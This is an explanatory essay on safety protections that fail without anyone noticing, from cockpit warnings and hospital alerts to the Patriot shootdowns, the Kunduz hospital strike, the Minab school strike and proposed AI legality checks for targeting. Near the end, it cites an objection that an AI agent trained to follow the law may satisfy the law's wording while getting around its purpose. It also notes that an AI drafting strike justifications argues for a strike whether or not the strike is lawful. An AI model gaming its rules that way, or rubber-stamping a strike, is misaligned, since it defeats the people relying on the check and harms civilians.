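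Some protections also have to be off part of the time. A take-off warning would be a dangerous distraction in the air, so designers made it silent in flight. Any fault that makes an aircraft on the ground register as airborne will therefore switch the warning off, even though the warning system is working as designed.

### Why a missing alert goes unnoticed

A doctor who receives a false alert can see that it is wrong. During the upgrade at Brigham and Women's, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms and cervical smears. A doctor can notice a missing alert only by remembering that it should have appeared, so doctors who need the reminder are less likely to notice that it is missing.

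A working protection is also normally silent. A pilot who always sets the flaps never hears the take-off warning outside a test, whether or not it works. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews forget the flaps once in 100,000 take-offs and the warning is not working on one take-off in 1,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in 100 million take-offs. Nearly all the failed warnings would have no consequences, and investigators would learn about the rare ones that ended in a crash.

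Hospital alerts appear far more often, but no single doctor sees them all. The lead-test fault removed about 208 alerts a day. If these had been spread across 400 doctors, each would have seen about one fewer every two days, among many other reminders. Doctors who have spent years clicking alerts away are also unlikely to complain that there are too few. At one hospital in the 2017 collection, an outside service that checked whether scans were appropriate produced more than 1,000 alerts a day. A connection fault stopped them all for four days, and the hospital received no complaints. Automated monitoring of the daily count revealed the fault.

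Any consequences come late and seem to have other causes. A child with undetected lead poisoning may have learning difficulties years later, and nobody is likely to connect them to a reminder that failed to appear in 2010. Even when users notice a fault, the people responsible for the system may not hear about it. At Brigham and Women's, Wright and colleagues found that users had often known about malfunctions that software developers and safety managers were mostly unaware of.

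### Who was relying on the protection

Perpignan is the clearest evidence of reliance. The captain slowed the aircraft towards a stall because he expected the protection to intervene. Otherwise, he would have had no reason to pull the stick fully back at that height.

The Detroit crew lacked a protection that might have saved them, but there is no evidence that they skipped the checklist because they were counting on it. The NTSB thought the first officer might have believed he had already extended the flaps, since he normally did so early in the taxi and had been busy with a change of runway. The investigators did find that the captain had come to depend on the first officer to start the checklists.

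According to the NTSB, the silence would have strengthened the crew's belief during the take-off that the flaps were set. When the stall warning started just after lift-off, they probably thought they had flown into wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, because controllers had been warning of it and storms were in sight. If they had suspected the flaps, they might have looked at the lever. The Madrid crew also failed to recognise the stall. CIAIAC attributes their original mistake to poor use of checklists and an interrupted departure rather than to reliance on the warning.

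The Lion Air crews lacked an alert that Boeing had meant them to have, but nothing suggests that they flew differently because they expected it. At the veterans' hospitals, however, the work required staff to rely on what the screen showed. A pharmacist who has never met a patient has to trust the list of prescriptions, and reading it more carefully would not reveal a missing drug.

It is harder to tell whether doctors relied on the Boston alerts. A doctor who never ordered lead tests without a reminder was relying on it, while one who would have forgotten some tests anyway merely lost some help. The hospital could have told these cases apart by comparing testing rates before the alert existed, while it worked and while it was silent. If testing fell back to its original level during the fault, doctors had only lost the alert's help, but if it fell below that level, the alert had probably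 made them less careful. Wright and colleagues counted alerts, not tests, so their results do not show which happened.

Engineers can rely on a protection without knowing it. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, reused some software from an earlier model, the Therac-20. The older machine also had hardware interlocks, physical safety circuits that stopped the beam if the settings were dangerous. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. A physicist later found one of the same software faults in the Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses.

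## When relying on a protection is reasonable

A nurse may prevent more harm by leaving dose checks to a dependable pump, because her attention is limited. If she recalculates every dose that the pump will check anyway, she has less time to notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. A list of lapses can make any reliance look foolish, because investigators write reports about flights that crashed when a protection was missing but rarely about flights that a working protection saved.

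If a clinician has grown used to a pump's limits and they stop working without any sign, more errors may reach patients than if the hospital had never bought the pump. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating a process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes using expected value, an average weighted by probability, to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The calculation requires estimates of how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how serious the consequences of each mistake are. This is harder to apply to a protection, because people miss more failures once they have a machine to rely on.

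### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one decision in 100 contains a serious error. People working unaided catch 90 percent of these errors. With a protection, they check less and catch only 50 percent, but the protection catches 98 percent of the errors they miss.

| Per 100,000 decisions | Errors people catch | Errors the protection catches | Errors that cause harm |
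|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 900 | 0 | 100 (0.1%) |
| Protection working | 500 | 490 | 10 (0.01%) |
| Protection silently dead | 500 | 0 | 500 (0.5%) |

While the protection works, harm falls to a tenth of its level before the protection was introduced. When the protection lapses silently, harm rises to five times that original level, because people still check only as much as they would if it were working.

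Let d be the share of decisions that people make during silent lapses. Overall harm is then:

harm = 0.01% × (1 − d) + 0.5% × d = 0.01% + 0.49% × d

Total harm equals the old level of 0.1 percent when d, the share of decisions affected by lapses, is about 18 percent. Below that, the protection reduces total harm even though people have become less careful. With d at 5 percent, for instance, harm is about a third of what it was, but nearly three quarters of it happens during the lapses.

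Making the protection more accurate hardly changes the break-even share, which is the share of decisions for which it could be not working before it did more harm than good. Even a perfect protection would raise that share only from 18 to 20 percent. People's own checking matters much more. If they still caught 80 percent of errors, the break-even share would be almost half. A better protection could even lower it, if people saw its good record and stopped checking almost entirely.

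The same arithmetic applies when a protection is working but misses some errors. The pumps in the Helsinki test caught every tenfold overdose but only 24 percent of the mix-ups between two drugs' rates. If nurses relaxed as much as the people in this example, 0.38 percent of decisions would end in a harmful mix-up, nearly four times the old level. Relaxing that much reduces harm only if the protection catches more than 80 percent of the errors people miss. A nurse could therefore reasonably rely on the pump to stop a tenfold overdose, while still checking herself that she has the right drug.

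### Lapses at busy times

Suppose the protection is not working 10 percent of the time. If people make decisions at a steady rate, d, the share of decisions made without the protection, is also 10 percent, and harm is about 0.06 percent, well below the old level. But if 40 percent of decisions fall within that same 10 percent of the time, harm is about 0.21 percent, twice the old level.

For this to happen, people would have to make decisions six times as fast during lapses as at other times. But even if they make them only twice as fast, nearly all the benefit disappears. A supplier who promises that a system will work 90 percent of the time is counting hours, so a buyer also needs to know how many decisions fall in the other 10 percent.

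Lapses and heavy demand can have a common cause. The ice that disabled the Air France crew's stall protection also forced them to fly by hand. Heavy use can also prolong a lapse, as when an infusion pump keeps its old dose limits because nobody has had a chance to restart it. And designers switch some protections off when people are busiest. The A320's automatic full thrust, for example, is off close to the ground. Crews have a great deal to do during approach and landing, when most accidents of the past 20 years happened, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

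In the example, people catch the same share of errors when they are busy as at other times. In practice, unaided people would probably miss more when busy, so the old level of harm would also have been higher at those times. The comparison would then favor the protection somewhat more.

### Assumptions with and without measurements

Experiments support the assumption that people catch fewer errors when they have a protection, but the size of the effect varies widely. Skitka's students missed about 14 times as many silent events with the aid as other students without it. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, wrong alerts multiplied the share of dangerous orders that students missed by only 1.6. The fivefold increase in the example lies between these.

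The break-even share of nearly 60 percent for the prescribing experiment counted only missed dangers. The students also left out safe drugs and made slips such as copying a dose wrongly. In total, they made 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with wrong ones, which puts the break-even share at about 40 percent. But every case in the experiment contained a dangerous order. A doctor who sees one dangerous order in a hundred might check less carefully, with or without software.

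The worked example also assumes that people make no more errors with the protection than without it, which the studies of taxi drivers give some reason to doubt. If the protection doubled the number of errors, the break-even share would fall from 18 to about 8 percent.

If a lapse is announced, and people notice and go back to catching 90 percent of errors, harm never rises above the old level, however long the lapse lasts. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that people may not fully return to their old catch rate, since doctors who knew the software was off found fewer growths than before it was introduced.

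The hardest figure to obtain is d. Wright and colleagues could measure how long the faulty alerts in Boston had been missing, but only for faults that somebody had discovered. For the lead-test reminder, d was close to 100 percent for 850 days, and for most of that time the hospital would have put it at zero. Given what the hospital knew, a doctor who relied on that reminder was not unreasonable, and the hospital, rather than the doctor, had the means to discover the fault.

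### Degrees of automation

A designer can also choose how much of a task to automate: software might highlight the relevant readings, recommend what to do about them, or act on its own. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch in 2014, that compared higher and lower degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and worse when the automation failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

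The measure was a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how consistently two things rise or fall together. The degree of automation had a correlation of +0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand. These figures give the direction of the effect but not its size, so the catch rates for the worked example can't come from them.

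The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure comes from very few results. A marking on the speed display gives a pilot information, while stall protection acts on it. Pilots might therefore cope worse with losing stall protection than with losing the marking, but the experiments tested aids that chose actions, whereas stall protection blocks them.

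Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation did not make these crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness of the situation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the failure of a valve in the plant, not of the automation, which guided crews through procedures and never failed. They also objected that the researchers had measured whether operators knew which readings were important but not whether they knew the current values. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

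The objection about the valve seems decisive for lapses. A crew whose software still works is like a pilot who loses an engine while the stall protection is on. But Wickens and colleagues accept that few studies have tested professionals in realistic conditions, and that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to them.

### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Accident statistics can show whether protections reduce harm overall, because they include flights on which the protections lapsed. Airbus divides airliners into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and better navigation, and the fourth, from 1988, has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. Fourth-generation aircraft have had 91 percent fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than third-generation aircraft, and none in the ten years to 2025.

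Some of this difference must have other causes. Fourth-generation aircraft also had 60 percent fewer fatal runway overruns and veer-offs per flight, which stall protection does little to prevent. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. Still, the drop was larger for the type of accident that envelope protection is meant to prevent, as one would expect if the protection works.

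Airbus's definitions leave out some accidents that matter here. The statistics cover only flights carrying passengers, cargo or mail, so they omit the crash at Perpignan. The loss-of-control category excludes any accident caused mainly by a failed system or component, so it could omit one that began with a failed protection. Airbus also places the 737 MAX in the third generation, although airlines first flew it in 2017, so its two crashes are not counted among the fourth generation's accidents.

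Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Even so, the omitted accidents are few compared with the 293 million fourth-generation flights to date. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says that IATA, the airlines' trade association, recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025 for aircraft of any generation. These accidents are now so rare that differences between the generations can be seen only over many years.

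### Medication errors after new ordering systems and pumps

Hospitals have also recorded large improvements, but the comparisons are weaker. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) pooled 16 studies of hospitals that had replaced paper orders with computerised ones. Medication errors fell by 54 percent. Injuries from such errors fell by 53 percent (95 percent confidence interval 29 to 69 percent) in the six studies that also counted them.

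Thirteen of the 16 studies compared the period before the change with the period after, so other improvements the hospitals made at the time could have contributed. Nuckols and colleagues also cite hospitals where errors, or even deaths, increased after the change. For chemotherapy, *Impact of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, a review that pooled eight studies, reports an average fall in errors of 81 percent, but the studies differed greatly and one found an increase.

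It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from automated checks. In the analysis by Nuckols and colleagues, systems with decision support, such as warnings about allergies and interactions, did not reduce errors significantly more than systems without it. Much of the benefit may have come from clear, complete orders, which doctors would still have if the allergy check failed. A study of a single alert gives a better idea of what a warning can do. The review *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 50 to 14 percent after a hospital introduced an alert for injections of the antipsychotic haloperidol, but it rates this evidence as low quality.

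The results for smart pumps are harder to reconcile. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review of earlier research, cites one study in which infusion errors fell by 80 percent. In another, pumps with dose limits stopped 1,136 errors in an adult intensive care unit over two years, 74 of them among the most dangerous. But when Husch and colleagues inspected infusions throughout a hospital that used ordinary pumps, they found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs, and estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a later British study, cites this result as a reason for caution.

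The difference may lie in what the researchers counted. A pump's records contain only the entries that its limits caught, whereas an inspector at the bedside also finds wrong rates within the limits. Most such errors do little damage. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps*, another review, cites hospital studies with error rates of up to about 60 percent, and recent studies in which at most 1.1 percent of the errors and discrepancies were potentially harmful. A pump that stops only the occasional enormous overdose could therefore miss nearly every error an inspector finds and still prevent much of the serious harm.

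## Military safeguards that were missing or bypassed

Armed forces have safeguards against attacking the wrong people, but some have failed. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2015, an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and in 2026 an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. These cases are direct evidence of how military safeguards fail. However, none of the safeguards is known to have been an AI legality check, so any conclusions drawn from these cases about such checks are inferences.

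### Patriot missiles in 2003

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In automatic mode, the computer fires at a threat unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve the shot. One protection for friendly aircraft is "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and the aircraft's transponder replies with the right code.

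On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it seemed to be coming at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen.

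The British board of inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had most likely failed (*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, Ministry of Defence, 2004). If so, probably neither crew knew. The airmen would have had every reason to warn controllers if they had known, and the Patriot crew could not tell a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder from a missile that had none. The Detroit crew took silence as a sign that all was well and the Patriot crew took it as a sign of an enemy, but in both cases it could also have meant that the equipment was not working.

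The board also criticised the software's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which were broad enough to cover many types from around the world when they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring unit and had a poorer picture of the airspace. The crew knew about this, which makes it an announced lapse.

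According to the board, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Army had taught this crew to recognise general types of threat but not to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot.

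According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown, so that the computer could not fire without a further step by a person. When an apparent missile track came up, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning to prepare for a possible shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had removed the safeguard without intending to give permission to fire.

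A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the attack the designers had in mind, with many missiles arriving at once. But in Iraq there were few missiles, and about 41,000 coalition flights passed some 60 Patriot units. The board pointed out that the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. It recommended giving operators more control.

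John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, led a study of the human side of the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that the Army left operators to supervise a machine without preparing them for the job. Testers had seen the software misclassify tracks years before the war, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. That training consisted largely of drills in carrying out a fixed sequence quickly. An operator who has practised only the sequence has little basis for deciding that the computer is wrong, and in automatic mode has only seconds to decide.

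By Hawley's count, American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war. A crew who trusted the computer would have been right nine times out of 11, but none of those nine targets was an anti-radiation missile. The system's success against ballistic missiles therefore gave the crew who shot down the Tornado no reason to believe the anti-radiation missile symbol.

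Of the three cases, Patriot is the best evidence that an armed force can teach people to rely too much on automation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong classification, which a missing IFF reply seemed to confirm. Researchers would call this a commission error. It is less certain that better training would have saved the Tornado, because a sceptical crew who believed they had a minute to live might also have fired.

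### The hospital at Kunduz

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, ran a trauma hospital in Kunduz. It had given the coordinates to American forces, who put the hospital on their no-strike list. Early on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship, which circles its target and fires cannon from its side, attacked the main building for about half an hour. MSF counted 42 dead: 24 patients, 14 staff and four people looking after patients.

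US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, published its investigation in April 2016. Afghan forces had asked for an attack on an Afghan intelligence agency building that they said the Taliban held. The building was several hundred metres from the hospital. The gunship took off more than an hour early because of a report that troops were under fire, without the usual crew briefing or the no-strike information that would have identified the hospital.

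A satellite link failed in flight, so the crew could no longer send video to their headquarters or exchange electronic messages with it. This also removed the obvious way to get the missing information after take-off.

The crew then came to believe someone had fired a missile at them, and moved farther from the city. When they entered the target's coordinates from there, their aiming system pointed to an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that matched the description they had received from the ground, found the hospital, and assumed it was the target. When they moved closer again, the aiming system pointed to the correct building, but they stayed with the one they had chosen by eye.

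At this point the crew relied too little on automation. They distrusted the system because it had just shown them a field, but they did not return to it once that reason no longer applied. A commander might similarly learn to disregard a legality check after it had flagged a few plainly lawful strikes.

About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the coordinates of the target building. Staff at the headquarters had the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody matched the coordinates to it. The investigators attributed this partly to the loss of video and messages, and partly to a belief at headquarters that troops on the ground needed help at once. MSF reached an American officer by telephone about 12 minutes after the attack began. The officers in charge took about 15 more minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

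The crew almost certainly knew that they had skipped their briefing and that the link was down, so for them the lapse counts as announced. They may still not have been thinking of the no-strike list when they chose the building. CENTCOM found that nobody in the aircraft or in the American ground force knew it was a hospital. Its published summary does not report that the crew expected someone at headquarters to check the coordinates, or that they took the lack of an objection as approval. Either would be natural for people who had just said what they were going to do and heard no objection.

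Software could have compared the radioed coordinates with the no-strike list in less than a second, so Kunduz is a good argument for automating at least this part of a legality check. But if the gunship had carried such software and taken off with the list empty, the software would have found no match for the hospital and given no warning, unless its designers had made it withhold results until someone loaded the list.

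CENTCOM concluded that some of those involved broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not regard the attack as a war crime, because they had not intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people faced disciplinary or administrative measures, and none faced criminal charges.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports that three missiles hit the compound in quick succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were there. Most were girls aged 7 to 12.

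Published death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Just Security reports that at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents were killed. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports that more than 150 people were killed, including 120 children.

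Satellite images from 2013 show the school as part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The American target database still described the site as it had been before the fence. The Washington Post (2026) quoted a person familiar with the strike who recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

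At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded in 2019 that the building was a school, but did so in a tool with no connection to the target database. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes the missed note in its summary of a Los Angeles Times report on the technical failures behind the strike. One of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that the findings never reached the database. This may be the same tool. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which gathers intelligence for the Pentagon, runs both the older target database and its replacement, which is behind schedule.

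The failure resembles the one at the veterans' hospitals, where correct information about a patient existed but the pharmacist's screen did not show it. The target database listed the Minab site as a military compound, so a planner could not have learned otherwise from the entry, however carefully he read it.

A further check should have caught the outdated entry for the Minab base. The New York Times (2026) reported that when the DIA's target data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify it against imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures. The base belonged to Iran's navy, which had not been a high priority for the DIA, and this may partly explain why the entry was old. But one of the vetting steps that might have exposed the mistake was reportedly optional. People who use a target list later may be unable to tell which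 targets went through an optional step unless the list records it.

### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had received warnings about the age of the data and approved the Minab targets anyway. If so, the case differs from that of the amiodarone alert in Boston, which lapsed silently. According to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, CNN's three sources described messages saying that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

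Two of the three sources said that commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets at the start of the war. Both said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. All three sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account. If their account is right, the warnings worked like the soft limits on an infusion pump.

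In this account, commanders seem to have known that the data needed checking and decided not to wait. Nothing in it suggests that they trusted a machine to catch their mistakes, so making people less complacent about automation would do little to prevent such a decision. A hard limit that kept a target off the strike list until somebody had checked it against recent images might have done more, though it would have slowed the start of the campaign.

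According to CNN's sources, the warnings concerned the age of the data. No published account mentions a warning that this building was a school. The difference matters because a warning that appears on a large part of a list does little to single out the dangerous entries. As an invented example, suppose 600 of the 1,000 targets on a list carry a stale-data warning, and two of those 600 have become schools. Only one warning in 300 would concern a school. A commander in a hurry could treat the warning as a formality, as the English prescribers did with their alerts.

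Checking all 600 would still find both schools. If each took an analyst an hour, 50 analysts could finish in 12 hours. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many real targets had warnings or how long vetting them again would have taken, so these figures can't show whether the delay would have been short, but they show why the commander's decision looks different for one target than for the whole list.

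The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March, before the reports of bypassed warnings, that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The warnings strengthen this argument, since a check is hard to call unfeasible if the only obstacle was a wish to save time. Commanders could answer that speed had military value on the first day of a war, but how strong that answer is depends on how much time checking would have taken.

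### The unpublished investigation

By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times. The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and CENTCOM has held it since. On 19 May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

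The investigation had not ended by July. Associated Press (2026) reported at the start of the month that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. On 13 July, lawmakers again demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said in an interview that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have led to the strike, but he doubted that there could be "a conclusive report".

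Cohen also found that commanders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence. After a strike, analysts first establish whether it hit the intended target and what damage it did. For this strike, they finished both stages within a week. In a third stage, the DIA usually reviews all the relevant images and other intelligence, but in early July it had still not received a request to do so. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such an important strike. One suspected that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment, after a DIA review the year before had contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

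A US official gave CNN a different explanation. He said the independent investigation replaced the third stage because the first results showed the case needed a thorough inquiry by people who had no part in the strike. He attributed the delay since April to having to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers. His account fits the history of the database, but it doesn't explain why Congress could not see the April version.

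The delay also has a practical consequence. According to CNN's sources, CENTCOM gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. If the database listed another school as part of a base, the people approving targets could not learn from the interviews how such an error gets past the checks.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its findings since. On 17 November, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum were still assessing from the available evidence whether the strike broke the law (*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, 2026). Five days later, Press TV reported that the Iranian government had submitted evidence to courts in the US and four European countries (*Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack*, 2026). Press TV is an Iranian state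 broadcaster, so this is one side's claim.

### Whether AI contributed

American forces used AI extensively in the campaign. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven combines data from many sensors and databases. In demonstrations described in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user picks a target that the software has detected, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same program.

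Much of the early public argument was about whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, had chosen the school. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, an essay on the strike, considers this the wrong question, because the campaign's targeting ran on Maven, which hardly anyone was discussing. The former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people for the mistake. The New York Times reported that the military's investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, but their conclusion is not public.

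These accounts may be compatible. People may have caused the error by letting a database entry go out of date, and software that ranked targets from that database would then have passed it on. AI could also have contributed without handling the entry, by helping planners produce targets faster than analysts could vet them. CNN's account of commanders in a rush is consistent with this but does not establish that software created the rush, since planners with paper lists could also have been in a hurry on the first day of a war.

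No published source establishes that anyone at Minab relied on an AI legality check, or that one existed for this strike, so citing the case as proof that commanders defer to such checks goes beyond the evidence. The claim that more automation would have prevented the strike also rests on an assumption about the data it would have used. A check that consulted only the target database would have found a naval base and raised no legal objection. The Decoder reports a more promising proposal from targeting experts, an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. The Pentagon has since announced a programme for AI agents and made changes to Maven.

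### The people who received the list

Some people may be warned of a lapse that others don't know about. In CNN's account, the commanders were warned that the data was old, although they may not have been warned that there was a school. After they approved the target, other people had to match it with a weapon and plan the missile's route, and a crew had to launch it.

A Tomahawk flies to a programmed location, often hundreds of kilometres away, and the crew who launch it cannot look at the building first, so they depend on earlier vetting. If they believed their strike list had been vetted, and nothing on it showed that commanders had passed over the warnings, they had no sign that this protection was missing.

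This is possible, but nobody has published evidence that it happened. The warnings may have remained visible to everyone who opened the target in the platform, in which case more people bypassed them than CNN's sources described. The later staff may also have known how old the data was. The interviews that CENTCOM has restricted could settle this if the investigators asked each person what they saw on the screen and what they believed somebody else had already checked.

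## How AI legality checks work and how they can fail unseen

Suppose a military staff proposes a strike on a warehouse full of rockets. Before a commander approves it, someone should check the facts, such as whether the rockets are still there and whether families have moved in next door. Someone should also check the law, which forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The staff may then write an explanation of why the strike is lawful.

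Developers have built or proposed AI tools for each of these tasks, but drafting a justification does not check whether a strike is legal. A program told to justify the warehouse strike starts from the conclusion that it is justified, and can argue fluently for the strike even if nobody should approve it.

| Tool | Output | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's ethical governor | A block on the weapon | Checking law | Prototype in simulation |
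| VISIMO and West Point assistant | Advice on a target package | Checking facts and law | Proof of concept |
| GenAI.mil | An answer to a typed question | Checking law | General chatbot in use |
| Legal drafting in the Maven Smart System | A justification for each strike | Drafting | Reported without a named source |
| Maven functions added after Minab | Flags on inconsistent intelligence | Checking facts | Reportedly in use |

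### Tools that block, advise or draft

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the strictest kind of check in the late 2000s. Before an autonomous weapon fired, his "ethical governor" would compare the attack with rules taken from the law of armed conflict and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may shoot. It would block any attack that broke those rules. Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in simulations. The governor depends on the facts it receives, so if the sensors label an ambulance as a troop carrier, the governor applies the rules for troop carriers.

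A newer proposal, "law-following AI", would train an AI agent to refuse illegal instructions. Hernandez Delgado (2025) objects in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent trained to satisfy a law's wording may find a way around its purpose.

VISIMO, a Pittsburgh company, has worked with the US Military Academy at West Point on an assistant for the military lawyers who advise commanders. In Federal News Network's *Military legal advisors are about to get a boost from artificial intelligence*, VISIMO's Alex Heit explains that the software would read a target package, the slides and images a staff assembles about a proposed target. If the strike looked lawful, the software would report that it had verified this, and a person would then decide. At the time of the interview, the developers were still building a proof of concept with Air Force funding.

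Heit cited the attack on the hospital at Kunduz as a mistake that another review might have prevented. But the gunship had the correct coordinates, and its crew chose the wrong building by eye after take-off. A tool that reviewed only the target package could have approved the intended building without checking the hospital.

Soon after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its chatbot for military personnel, someone asked it about a hypothetical commander who ordered a missile strike on a suspected drug boat, then ordered a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI* that the chatbot called the second order "unambiguously illegal" and said a service member "would be required to disobey" it. The evidence is a screenshot in an anonymous Reddit post, though the news site Straight Arrow News found a military source who had received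 a similar answer.

The user had supplied all the important facts, so the chatbot only had to apply the law. A real commander might type that two crew members were still with the boat and its cargo, without mentioning the wreckage. The chatbot would then assess a different strike from the one the commander was about to order.

The report that comes closest to describing a legality check used in combat concerns the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform. Livingstone (2026) wrote in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The article, which Air Force Times also carried, gives no source for this. CSIS describes several of Maven's language-model tools, partly from unpublished documents by Palantir, which builds Maven, and does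 not mention legal drafting. But its list is incomplete, and one of the tools lets users build their own functions without writing code, so a unit could have built one to draft legal justifications.

If every strike comes with a justification, a commander can't tell lawful strikes from unlawful ones just by checking that a justification exists. The commander would have to read it, and may have little time to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that, according to Palantir's technology chief, planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and can now be done by one person in four hours, which works out to about 14 seconds per strike.

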